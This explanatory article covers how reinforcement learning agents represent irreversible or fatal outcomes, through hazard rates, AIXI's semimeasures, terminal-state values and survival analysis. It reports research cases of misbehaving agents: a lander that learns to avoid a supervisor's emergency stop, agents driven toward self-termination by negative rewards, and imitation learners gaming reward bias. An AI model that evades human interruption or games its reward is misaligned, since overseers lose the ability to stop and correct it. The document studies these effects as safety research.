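# How learning agents can model irreversible outcomes they can never observe

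## Irreversible outcomes and why a learner may never observe them

A robot learning to walk near the edge of a cliff is a learning agent, a system that chooses actions, receives observations and changes its behaviour in response. By walking, it can learn that gravel slips and that long strides cover ground faster than short ones. It cannot learn this way how often a step near the edge ends in a fall, because the first fall destroys it. Making a sensible estimate of that probability, and of how bad a fall would be, is a problem for reinforcement learning (the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error) and for statistics, where researchers have long worked with incomplete records of deaths and breakdowns.

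In reinforcement learning, the robot is in some *state* (its position, its speed, the angle of each joint) at each time step and takes an *action*, such as a set of motor commands. It then receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The robot's task is to find a policy with a high expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less because of *discounting*, which multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts as about 0.37. The foot of the cliff is an *absorbing state*, which the robot cannot leave by any action.

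Many practice problems leave this last feature out. In *Cliff Walking*, a standard exercise in the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, a player crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns with a cliff along the bottom. The player loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping over the edge, which also returns it to the start. It can therefore fall and try again until its estimate is good. It can make observations from only 37 of the 48 squares, none of them at the foot of the cliff. Leike (2016) draws the same contrast with Atari games in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. A player that loses a game starts again, while a robot that drives off a real cliff may never be able to use what it learned. Leike added that the algorithms of the time learned about bad states only by visiting them.

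### Irreversible, unobservable and rare

The fall has three properties that are easy to confuse, though each can occur without the others. An outcome is *irreversible* if some earlier state can't be reached again afterwards. It is *unobservable* to an agent if the agent receives no observation of it. It is *rare* if its probability per step is low.

| Example | Is there a way back? | Does the agent observe it? | Can the agent learn its frequency by waiting? |
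|---|---|---|---|
| A software agent deletes the only copy of an archive | No | Yes | Yes, at the price of an archive each time |
| The robot falls and breaks up | No | No | No |
| An agent throws away a key without knowing that it will need it | No | Not at the time | Only if the loss comes to light later |
| Someone switches the robot off overnight | Yes | Only as a gap in its clock | Yes |
| A sensor fails once in 100,000 steps and recovers after a restart | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it waits long enough |

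The robot's fall is a *fatal outcome*, an irreversible outcome that also ends the agent's observations. Fatal outcomes can be common. Even if half of all robots that try a certain ledge fall from it, no robot still walking has such a fall in its own record. A sensor fault that has not happened yet is also missing from the record, but the robot will eventually record one if it keeps running.

Agents survive many irreversible outcomes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, includes objects pushed off a table and out of reach, motors burnt out by overload, and torn cloth. But an agent that survives may not recognise what it has done. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses the term "goal loss" for a step that takes an agent from a state where it can still reach its goal to one where it cannot, and allows that the agent may be unable to tell. The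 lost key is one example. Shaik and Venkataraman describe another, in which some software infers irreversibility from the order of observations. It fails once an object lies still on the floor, because two successive views of the object are identical to each other, as they would be if it were lying safely on the table.

Definitions of irreversibility differ on borderline cases. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) defines it as a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain its goal, which would exclude a deleted archive that no current task requires. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) measure it by the time and energy needed to undo a change, so smashing a glass jar is less reversible than taking off its lid. They treat states in which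 the agent's sensors, policy and motors no longer work as the most irreversible. They add that this finality is relative to the agent, since an engineer might still rebuild a robot that has fallen off a cliff, although the robot could not bring this about through its own actions.

### Hazard and survival

The *hazard* is the probability that an event happens in the next step, given that it has not happened yet. The *survival probability* over n steps is the probability of getting through all of them, which is a product:

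S(n) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the hazard at the first step, p₂ at the second, and so on. Each hazard is conditional on survival so far, so the product formula holds even when the steps are not independent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) design an agent that tries to maximise this product. They also point out that in the real world an agent sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was.

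With a constant hazard p, the robot's chance of lasting n steps is (1 − p)^n. If p = 0.001, that chance is one half at about 693 steps, about 37% at 1,000 and 0.7% at 5,000. For a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, the robot would need a hazard of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

If the hazard never drops below some fixed positive number, the probability of survival tends to zero, however small that number is. A learner can avoid this by becoming more careful, but only if the hazard falls fast enough. Suppose the hazard is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The hazard shrinks towards zero, but so does the probability of surviving n steps, which is 1/(n + 1). If the hazards are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of survival approaches one half.

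Discounting can represent the risk of an irreversible end. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives the usual discount γ^t from a known, constant hazard, with γ as the probability of continuing at each step. On that reading, an agent with γ = 0.99 faces a 1% chance at each step that everything stops. Similarly, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) multiply every transition probability by γ and assign the remaining probability to an absorbing end state. This is a poor model of the cliff because a single γ sets the same risk at the edge as a kilometre inland, whatever the robot does.

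The robot will rarely know its hazard exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) therefore averages the survival probability over the agent's beliefs about the hazard, which gives a different result from calculating survival at the average hazard. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002. The average is again 0.001, but the probability of surviving 1,000 steps is now the average of 100% and 13.5%, about 57% instead of 37%.

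### Ergodic environments and resets

An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can reach every state from every other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe such an environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They criticize authors for presenting ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own.

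The mathematics depends on this assumption. A typical guarantee limits an agent's *regret*, the difference between the reward the best policy would have collected and the reward the agent did collect. In one bound that Leike cites, regret after t steps is at most about d × S × √(A × t), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the "diameter", roughly the average number of steps needed to get from one state to any other. Since √t grows more slowly than t, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The diameter also limits how long the agent needs to recover from a bad state. If the environment contains even one ledge with no way back, d is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

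Resets can also keep a learner from observing irreversible outcomes. Much training runs in *episodes*, and after each one the simulator or a person returns the robot to a starting position. (If a time limit ends the episode, nobody learns what would have happened next, which statisticians call censoring.) In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's experiments, a simulated arm moved objects around on a table. They measured "absorption", the share of test runs that ended in a state with no way back. For agents without resets, it rose from 10% to 95% as the targets moved closer to the table's edge, while for agents with resets it stayed at zero. The experimenters then added a shelf within the arm's reach, just below the edge. Absorption fell to zero, almost by definition, because the shelf removed the state with no way back. The more informative result is that objects left the table equally often with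 and without the shelf, so the shelf changed the consequence of the arm's mistake but not how often it happened.

An agent that can't rely on resets or repair needs some other help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell beforehand which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. The paper groups the ways around this into three: assume that all errors are recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge of what is safe, or let it ask someone.

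They also identify a less obvious way to assume the problem away, which is to judge the agent only against the best that anyone could do from its current state. By that standard an agent in Hell succeeds, since every action there is as good as any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) make the same observation in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, noting that an agent in a trap is acting optimally under a common definition of optimality.

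In a related use of the term, a reward process is "ergodic" when the average over one agent's long life equals the average over many agents at a single moment. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so the direct route is better for a fleet whose owner can replace every destroyed robot for free. But a single robot that always takes the direct route can expect only 8,910 points over its life. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

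Baumann and colleagues conclude that expected reward is the wrong objective for a single agent, but the delivery robot example does not quite support this. Over a fixed number of trips, the direct route has the higher expected total reward for up to 22 trips, and the safe route does from 23 onwards. Maximising expected reward therefore already favours the safe route when the total covers the robot's whole working life. The error is to average the reward trip by trip, as if a new robot set out each time.

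### Updating beliefs about a fall that has not happened

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The agent starts with a *prior*, its probability for each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. The agent multiplies the two for each hypothesis and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the *posterior*.

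Suppose the robot is on a ledge that is either sound, with a hazard of 0.001 per step, or loose, with a hazard of 0.01, and that its prior is 50% for each. It takes 100 steps without falling. The likelihood of that is 0.999^100 = 0.905 on a sound ledge and 0.99^100 = 0.366 on a loose one, so the posterior probability that the ledge is loose is 0.366 / (0.905 + 0.366), or about 29%. The robot's camera then detects a crack in the rock. If 60% of loose ledges and 10% of sound ones have such a crack, updating again raises the probability that the ledge is loose from 29% to about 71%.

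| | Probability that the ledge is loose | Chance of a fall on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 0.55% |
| After 100 steps without a fall | 29% | 0.36% |
| After the crack | 71% | 0.74% |

The robot has revised its estimate twice without falling, because its hypotheses connect the fall to things it can see. A safe explorer has to learn about an action before trying it, so Moldovan and Abbeel build such connections into their agent's beliefs, which lets evidence about one place bear on others. The weakness of this approach is that the robot cannot have learned from its own falls that 60% of loose ledges have cracks, or that a loose ledge has a hazard of 0.01. Those figures have to come from someone else's falls, a geologist or a physical model. It is also disputed whether a survivor may treat its own survival as ordinary evidence, as the first update did.

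### How likely and how bad

The robot's decision depends on the expected loss from a fall, which is the probability of falling multiplied by the number of points lost. A 1% chance per step of losing 100 points and a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000 both give an expected loss of 1 point per step. Over 100 steps, the smaller loss has a 63% chance of occurring at least once, but the larger has only a 1% chance. An agent that simply averages the rewards it has received will therefore usually estimate the expected loss from the larger danger as zero.

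For a fatal outcome, the agent's experience provides neither the probability nor the size of the loss, and evidence about one may not help to estimate the other. The crack in the rock makes a fall more probable, but it doesn't show whether the drop is two metres or two hundred. In *Cliff Walking* the penalty is 100 points because a programmer chose that number. A real robot's rewards stop when it breaks up, so estimating the loss requires a judgement about what the robot would otherwise have done and what others would lose from the fall. A tenfold error in that judgement distorts the expected loss as much as a tenfold error in the probability of falling, and further study of the ledge won't correct it.

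## How an agent can represent and value its own end

To take the cliff into account, the robot needs a way to represent the possibility that its observations will stop, and a number for how bad that would be. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that a well-known theoretical agent already has both, although nobody designed it with death in mind.

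### AIXI and the missing probability

The agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are roughly all the environments a computer program can simulate. Each has a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people build may behave differently.

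Some programs on AIXI's list run forever after certain histories without producing the next percept. No general method can detect which programs will do this (the halting problem), so AIXI can't remove them from the list. It has to work with *semimeasures* instead of ordinary probability distributions. An ordinary distribution gives the possible next percepts probabilities that sum to 1, while in a semimeasure they may sum to less. Suppose one hypothesis about the robot's next step gives a probability of 0.7 to firm rock, 0.2 to loose gravel and 0 to every other percept. These sum to 0.9, which leaves a shortfall of 0.1.

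Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at this step. The agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action, so if no percept arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again. A suitable semimeasure can express any sequence of these death probabilities (hazards), constant or changing.

### Why the end is worth zero

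A more familiar way to represent death is an absorbing state. Martin and colleagues proved that for an agent that maximises expected reward, a shortfall is equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0.

The proof starts by adding one new percept to the environment, a "death-percept" with a reward of 0. Its probability is the amount by which the other percepts' probabilities fall short of 1, here 0.1, so the total is now 1. Once the death-percept occurs, it recurs at every later step with probability 1, whatever the agent does, which makes death an absorbing state.

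The value of a policy in either environment is a sum over all future steps and all possible histories:

V = sum of (discount at step k) × (reward at step k) × (probability of the history up to step k)

Histories in which the agent is still alive have the same rewards and probabilities in both environments, so they contribute the same terms. The environment with the absorbing state has extra terms for the steps after death, but the reward in each is 0, so the totals are equal for every policy. An agent that calculates with semimeasures therefore acts as if death were followed by a reward of 0 at every step forever, although its definition doesn't assign a reward to death.

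### Positive and negative rewards

Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices. If the reward for each step is 1 point lower, every policy loses the same total and the ranking stays the same. This fails when some policies end the episode early, because the deductions stop when the agent dies.

Suppose the robot can stay on the path and receive a reward of 0.6 per step forever, or step off the cliff, which is certain to destroy it before it receives another percept. The discount factor is 0.9, so the total discounted value of a constant reward is ten times the reward per step.

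| | Stay on the path | Step off |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards between 0 and 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Every reward lowered by 1 | −4 | 0 |
| The reward after death also lowered by 1 | −4 | −10 |

With the original rewards, the robot stays on the path. After the deduction it steps off, because 0 is better than −4. The remedy, shown in the last row, is to represent death explicitly and change its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues proved that the sign of the rewards has this effect in general for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are non-negative and at least one available action has a value other than zero, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They describe this as a shift of the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], but the proof of death-seeking requires rewards strictly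 below zero, because an agent that could live on at exactly 0 per step would be indifferent between living and dying.

With non-negative rewards, the guarantee covers only certain, immediate death, so it protects the agent less than it may seem to. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 without risk. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount is 1/2 at the first step and halves at each step after that. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If both rewards are lowered by 1, neither is negative, but always taking action 1 is now worth 0 and always taking action 2 is worth 1/3, so the agent accepts an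 even chance of death at every step.

Martin and colleagues suggest a possible use for this sensitivity. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to end itself once it became competent enough to do so, which might stop a dangerously capable system without anyone specifying the danger in advance. They call the proposal tentative and concede that an agent trying to destroy itself is also a hazard to others.

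Hutter, writing with Wyeth, has since questioned whether the shortfall in probability should count as death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that stops producing predictions may just be a poor predictor of a world that carries on. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, so that it could belong to any continuation of the history. A pessimistic agent then assigns it to the worst continuation.

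If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, and the result is the same as before. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives −1 at every step. Stepping off the cliff is then worth −10, as in the last row of the table, so the robot stays on the path. But this pessimism does not always make the agent cautious. In the environment with rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, which raises the value of always taking action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3. The pessimistic agent therefore takes the risk that the agent with the death reading declined. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. Both readings require someone to choose how to fill the gap.

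### What a survivor learns about its hazard

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the hazard as well. Every risky environment has a safe counterpart, obtained by dividing the probabilities of the next percepts by their sum. In the ledge example, 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.78 and 0.22. Rock and gravel have the same relative probabilities in both environments, which differ only in the probability that a percept arrives at all.

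Each time the agent receives an observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the risky environment by 1 minus the hazard, here 0.9. Since a hazard is never negative, these odds can never rise. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and a dead agent does not update. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

Suppose the true hazard is 1% per step and the agent starts with even odds between the risky environment and its safe counterpart. If it survives 100 steps, it gives the risky environment a probability of 27%, and after 500 steps, 0.65%. It then estimates the hazard at about 1 in 15,000 per step, instead of the true 1 in 100. Only about one agent in 150 would survive that long, and it is disputed whether the survivor has made a mistake. AIXI's prior odds would not be even, but they differ from even by a fixed factor, and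 surviving long enough at a constant hazard would outweigh that factor.

Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimated hazard, on the path it actually takes, tends to 0 with probability 1. This limit concerns only histories that go on forever. With a constant hazard of 1%, the probability of surviving forever is 0. A statement that holds "with probability 1" may fail on any set of histories whose total probability is 0, so here it may fail on every endless history. The theorem is therefore vacuous in this case, and it does not prove that survivors become completely and wrongly confident of their safety.

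The theorem is informative if the hazard falls fast enough for permanent survival to be possible, as with hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. But then the true hazard also tends to 0, and AIXI's estimate is correct in the limit. Under the theorem, the probability that an agent survives forever while remaining wrong about a persistent danger is therefore never positive. The false confidence occurs in finite histories, like the run of 500 steps. The theorem can also be read as describing what AIXI would come to believe if the percepts kept arriving, because the proof bounds the agent's total error using the probabilities of the safe counterpart, in which every history is endless.

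An agent that has stopped expecting to die may still believe that some other action would kill it. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. The agent keeps taking the safe action, which has a hazard of 0 even in the risky environment, so each step leaves the odds unchanged. After a million steps, the agent is as convinced that the jump is fatal as it was at the start.

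Whether AIXI jumps depends on its prior, though Martin and colleagues assume it never does. Suppose AIXI believes there is a 40% chance that the jump is fatal, and otherwise expects a reward of 1 per step after jumping, against 0.5 on the path. The jump then has an expected reward of 0.6 per step, so AIXI jumps. AIXI did not learn this 40% estimate from experience, and no experience on the safe path can correct it.

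### The same zero in working systems

Programmers put the same zero into ordinary reinforcement learning when they mark a state as terminal. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for each state and action. After every step it moves that estimate towards a target, which *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive, writes as

y = r + γ × (1 − c) × max Q(next state, next action)

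where r is the reward just received and c is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. A collision therefore removes the whole second term. If r contains no penalty for the crash, the learner treats everything after it as worth 0.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced a persistent fault in imitation learning to this zero. In the methods they studied, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner receives a reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. One common reward formula is always positive, so the learner has a reason to keep the episode going whether or not the expert did. Another common formula is always negative, which gives the learner a reason to end the episode early.

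The paper's smallest example has a start, a halfway point and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the positive formula, the expert's route is worth about 0.77. If the learner goes back from the halfway point to the start and sets out again, it receives nothing for the backward step but collects the reward for the first stretch twice. Its total is about 1.06, which is higher than the expert's even though no expert took this detour.

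The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. They replaced the discriminator with a constant, so that it carried no information about the expert. The learner still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it received reward for every step it stayed upright.

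Their correction is to give the absorbing state a reward of its own and to learn that reward from data. They add a marker to each state that shows whether the episode is over, and let the discriminator compare the expert's endings with the learner's. The return from the last action becomes

R = r(last action) + γ × r(absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

In practice, letting the algorithm build up the second term step by step was more stable than inserting the formula. On simulated robot-arm tasks with 600 human demonstrations, the uncorrected method with positive rewards failed completely, while the corrected method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

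The correction treats all endings alike. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested it in small grid worlds where an episode can end at the goal, in lava or at the wrong door. Because a single absorbing state represented every ending, the learner could get the value of a proper ending by reaching a bad one, and it settled on poor policies. They proposed a reward that can be positive or negative and proved that it removes both biases if the discriminator is perfect, but early in training the discriminator is far from perfect. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that such a reward is mostly negative at that stage, because an untrained learner is easy to tell from an expert, and that learners often respond by ending the episode.

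The problem still arises in robotics. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson et al., 2026) fine-tunes large robot control models and shifts the learned reward so that it is always negative, because otherwise a robot could get more reward by never finishing its task. The shift suits the paper's tasks, where success leads to the absorbing state, but it would make falling attractive to a robot beside a cliff.

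*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) describes a simulated agent that did something very similar. The agent trained in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft that gives 1 point for each of 22 achievements and adds or subtracts 0.1 for each unit of health gained or lost. Starving from full health therefore loses the agent 0.9 points, while walking into lava ends the episode with no loss of points. The trained agent ended 69% of 10,000 test episodes in lava. Just before entering the lava, its food, water or energy was almost always nearly exhausted, and in 72% of cases its estimate of future reward was below zero.

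The rewards alone can explain most of these states, which Naderi and colleagues describe as "depressed". In the other 28%, the estimate was not negative and the cause may have been error. When the researchers added a penalty for dying, which they set at 2 points, the behaviour stopped and the agent did much better at the two hardest achievements. Before that, the agent had entered lava thousands of times without learning that this was bad, because its rewards did not make it a bad outcome.

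Some engineers deliberately set the value of an agent's end to zero. In *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, breaking a constraint gives the robot a probability δ of losing all future reward, which scales that reward by 1 − δ, while the simulation continues. This uses AIXI's shortfall as a penalty, and it deters the robot only if its expected future reward is positive. *SoloParkour* (2024), which adopted the method, therefore gives its robot a bonus of 0.5 per step for surviving and raises any negative total to zero.

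Assigning zero value to whatever follows a terminal state can also make a harmless interruption look fatal. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated moon lander under a supervisor who could press an emergency stop. In one test, they marked the stop as terminal but attached no penalty to it. The lander still learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They solved this by continuing to count the estimated value of the state that would have come next, since the stop ended only the recording of the flight.

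### Caution and gambling near a catastrophe

The value assigned to the end also affects how an agent behaves when the end is merely close. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied an agent whose state S is a whole number, with an absorbing catastrophe at 0 and below. The agent is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about the expected total of its discounted rewards. Its safe action changes S by a fixed amount s. Its risky action adds w with probability p and otherwise subtracts l. The reward is the change in S. The best achievable value V then satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

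V(S) = the larger of
 safe: s + β × V(S + s)
 risky: p × [w + β × V(S + w)] + (1 − p) × [−l + β × V(S − l)]

Here β is the discount factor, and at the catastrophe V equals V_cat, a fixed number that is zero or negative. Chen solved the equation for 495 combinations of these numbers.

In growing environments, both actions improve the agent's position on average at each step, and the risky one improves it more. In one of Chen's cases, the safe action adds 1, while the risky one adds 24 with probability 65% and subtracts 30 otherwise, an average gain of 5.1. With β = 0.95 and V_cat = −100, the agent still takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss would be fatal.

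In declining environments both actions make things worse on average, and the safe one does less damage. Near the catastrophe, the agent now gambles. It did so in all 69 declining cases. In one of them the safe action subtracts 16, and the risky one adds 30 with probability 40% and subtracts 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. V_cat is −100,000 and β is again 0.95. At S = 10 the comparison is easy to check by hand:

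- The safe action leads straight to catastrophe. It is worth −16 + 0.95 × (−100,000) = −95,016.
- The risky action has a 60% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of reaching S = 40. Even if the agent only ever plays safe from there, it survives for two more steps and meets the catastrophe on the third, which makes S = 40 worth about −85,783. The risky action is then worth at least −89,616.

The gamble scores more than 5,000 points higher, although it can only delay catastrophe, which is certain in a declining environment. Discounting makes a later catastrophe count for less.

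This result depends on V_cat, which can also be 0 in Chen's model. At S = 10 the safe action is then worth −16, and the risky one at most about −24, because winning would only expose the agent to further losses. The agent therefore takes the safe action, which leads directly to the catastrophe, as AIXI does when all its rewards are negative. The modeller's choice of V_cat thus determines whether a risk-neutral agent in decline tries to delay the catastrophe or reach it sooner.

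V_cat matters less when the agent is far from the catastrophe. There, in a growing environment, a loss lowers the agent's value by a fixed multiple of what a win adds. The multiple is about 2.23 in the growing case above, and still 2.14 if gains and losses are the same size. In Chen's formula, it depends on p, β and the ratio of loss to gain, but not on V_cat.

Chen also checked that an agent can learn these policies by trial and error. A Q-learning agent's learned values came close to the exact ones, with correlations of 0.98 in the growing case and 1.00 in the declining case. The agent trained for 500,000 episodes, restarting each time like the player in *Cliff Walking*, but the restarts gave it no information about how much a catastrophe should count.

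### Who sets the value of the end

Suppose two worlds differ only in the penalty for the robot's destruction, which is 2 points in one and 100,000 in the other. Until it falls, a robot following the same policy receives the same observations and rewards in both. Its record is equally likely under either hypothesis, so Bayes' rule leaves its beliefs about the penalty unchanged. As with the crack in the ledge, evidence can help only if the prior already links the penalty to something the robot can observe, and a designer or a model has to supply that link.

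A small error in the reward assigned to the end can cause a large error in its value. *LS-IQ* (2023), another paper on imitation learning, gives the value of an absorbing state as its reward per step divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in that reward leads to an error of 10 in the value.

An agent can't learn from demonstrations how bad its own end would be, even though Kostrikov and colleagues' method learns the reward of the absorbing state from them. The demonstrations only show how experts' episodes end. If experts never fall off cliffs, the discriminator can learn that falling is unlike expert behavior, but not whether a fall would scratch the agent's casing or destroy the agent.

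The argument is weaker when someone can still assess an irreversible harm after it happens. An agent that deletes the only copy of an archive is still running when its owner complains, so the complaint can affect its rewards. If a fall destroys a robot, its owner may see the wreck, buy a replacement, and include the price in what the next robot learns from. The owner's experience can then supply at least part of the value the next robot assigns to such a fall.

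In experiments by Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor pressed an emergency stop on seeing trouble ahead, and the learner recorded a cost of 1 without having to crash. A learner that only tried to avoid stops succeeded in 62% of test runs, but in just 1% when the stops came 32 steps late. It could avoid stops by staying away from the ground. A learner that also stayed close to an earlier, partly competent policy succeeded in 99% of runs, whether or not the stops were late. The stops were useful evidence about what to avoid, but the experimenters again chose the cost, which was the same for a hard landing as for the loss of the craft.

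A repair bill leaves out the value of the robot's lost years of work, which someone has to estimate from a model or from the records of similar robots. If the harm leaves no witnesses, no one can draw up a bill, so someone has to set the whole figure before the event.

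## What missing endings do to an estimate

A robot cannot log its own destruction, but an owner with several robots can record what happens to each. Suppose ten robots walk the same cliff path. Three fall and are destroyed, after 40, 60 and 100 hours. The owner ends the trial at 100 hours, with the other seven still intact. The owner wants to estimate the hazard per hour, even though most of the robots have not fallen.

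The seven intact robots are *right-censored*, meaning the owner knows only that they had not fallen when observation stopped. They still matter to the estimate because every hour a robot walked safely is evidence about the hazard.

### Events divided by exposure

To use all ten robots, treat each hour as a step with the same hazard p. The robot that fell in its 40th hour first got through 39 hours, so its record has probability (1 − p)^39 × p. The record of a robot stopped at 100 hours has probability (1 − p)^100, with no factor for a fall. Multiplying all ten gives the likelihood

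L(p) = p³ × (1 − p)^897

because the robots got through 39 + 59 + 99 + 700 = 897 hours safely and fell in three. This is largest at p = 3/900, or one fall per 300 hours. In continuous time, the likelihood of d events in a total exposure of T hours is λ^d × e^(−λT), where λ is the hazard. The slope of its logarithm is d/λ − T, which is zero at λ = d/T. The estimate is again the number of events divided by the total exposure. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) describes the same calculation turned upside down as customary in US military testing, where total test time divided by failures gives the mean time between failures.

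| What the owner does | Calculation | Hazard per hour | Implied chance of lasting 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all ten records | 3/900 | 0.0033 | 72% |
| Leaves out the seven intact robots | 3/200 | 0.015 | 22% |
| Counts the seven stops as falls | 10/900 | 0.011 | 33% |
| Loses the records of the three that fell | 0/700 | 0 | 100% |

Leaving out the intact robots makes the path look four and a half times as dangerous as it should, while losing the destroyed ones makes it look perfectly safe. The first mistake is tempting because the intact robots have no failure time to record. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) demonstrates it with 1,000 simulated patients, about 31% of them censored. The true median survival time was 25. Excluding the censored patients gave an estimate of 22.1, and a method that included them gave 25.1.

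That method was the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which does not need a constant hazard. At each fall, it multiplies the survival probability by the share of robots still walking that did not fall. For the ten robots, this gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8, or 70% at 100 hours, and no estimate for later hours. The constant-hazard estimate implies that 5% of robots would last 900 hours, but the trial's 900 hours of walking were spread across ten robots, and none walked for more than 100. If joints wear out, those early hours are a poor guide to how likely a robot is to fall later.

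Three falls is also a small sample. An approximate 95% interval for the hazard runs from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 100 per hour. The figure of 3/200 still lies outside that interval, so the mistake matters more here than the small sample.

### Records that start too late

*Left truncation* means that a case enters the record only if it survives until recording starts. Suppose the owner hands out logbooks at hour 50. The robot that fell after 40 hours never gets one, so the logbooks contain no trace of it. Nine robots and two falls remain. Counting their hours from the start gives 2/860, or 0.0023 falls per hour, which is biased downwards because no robot with a logbook could have fallen in its first 50 hours.

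Counting only the hours after each robot received its logbook corrects the bias. That leaves 10 + 50 + 350 = 410 hours and a hazard of 2/410, or 0.0049. In this small sample, the corrected estimate is further from 3/900 than the biased one. With more robots, the corrected estimate's error would shrink, while the other estimate would remain biased. The correction requires the time of entry to be independent of the time of the event, as stated in *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation*. Giving the first logbooks to the sturdiest robots would violate this condition.

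Alligon and colleagues give a well-known example of this bias. One study found that actors who had won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. A later analysis of the same data found no significant difference. Winners had to live long enough to win, and the first study had credited those years to the award.

Losing the records of all three destroyed robots is an extreme case, as if each robot received its logbook only when it came home at hour 100. No robot then has any hours after entry, so the corrected estimate is 0/0. The remaining records give no information about the hazard, whereas a complete record of 700 hours without a fall would put a plausible upper limit on it. If the owner remembers that ten robots set out, the hazard can be estimated from the seven that returned, since (1 − p)^100 = 0.7 gives p of about 0.0036.

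Past catastrophes that left no survivors would be missing from every record in the same way. Researchers disagree about whether this "anthropic shadow" biases estimates of risk.

### When danger causes the stop

The estimate of 3/900 also depends on why the owner stopped the seven robots. The trial had a fixed end, so the stop was unrelated to how close any robot was to falling. Censoring is *informative* if the stop is evidence about the event, for example when a supervisor stops every robot that starts to slip.

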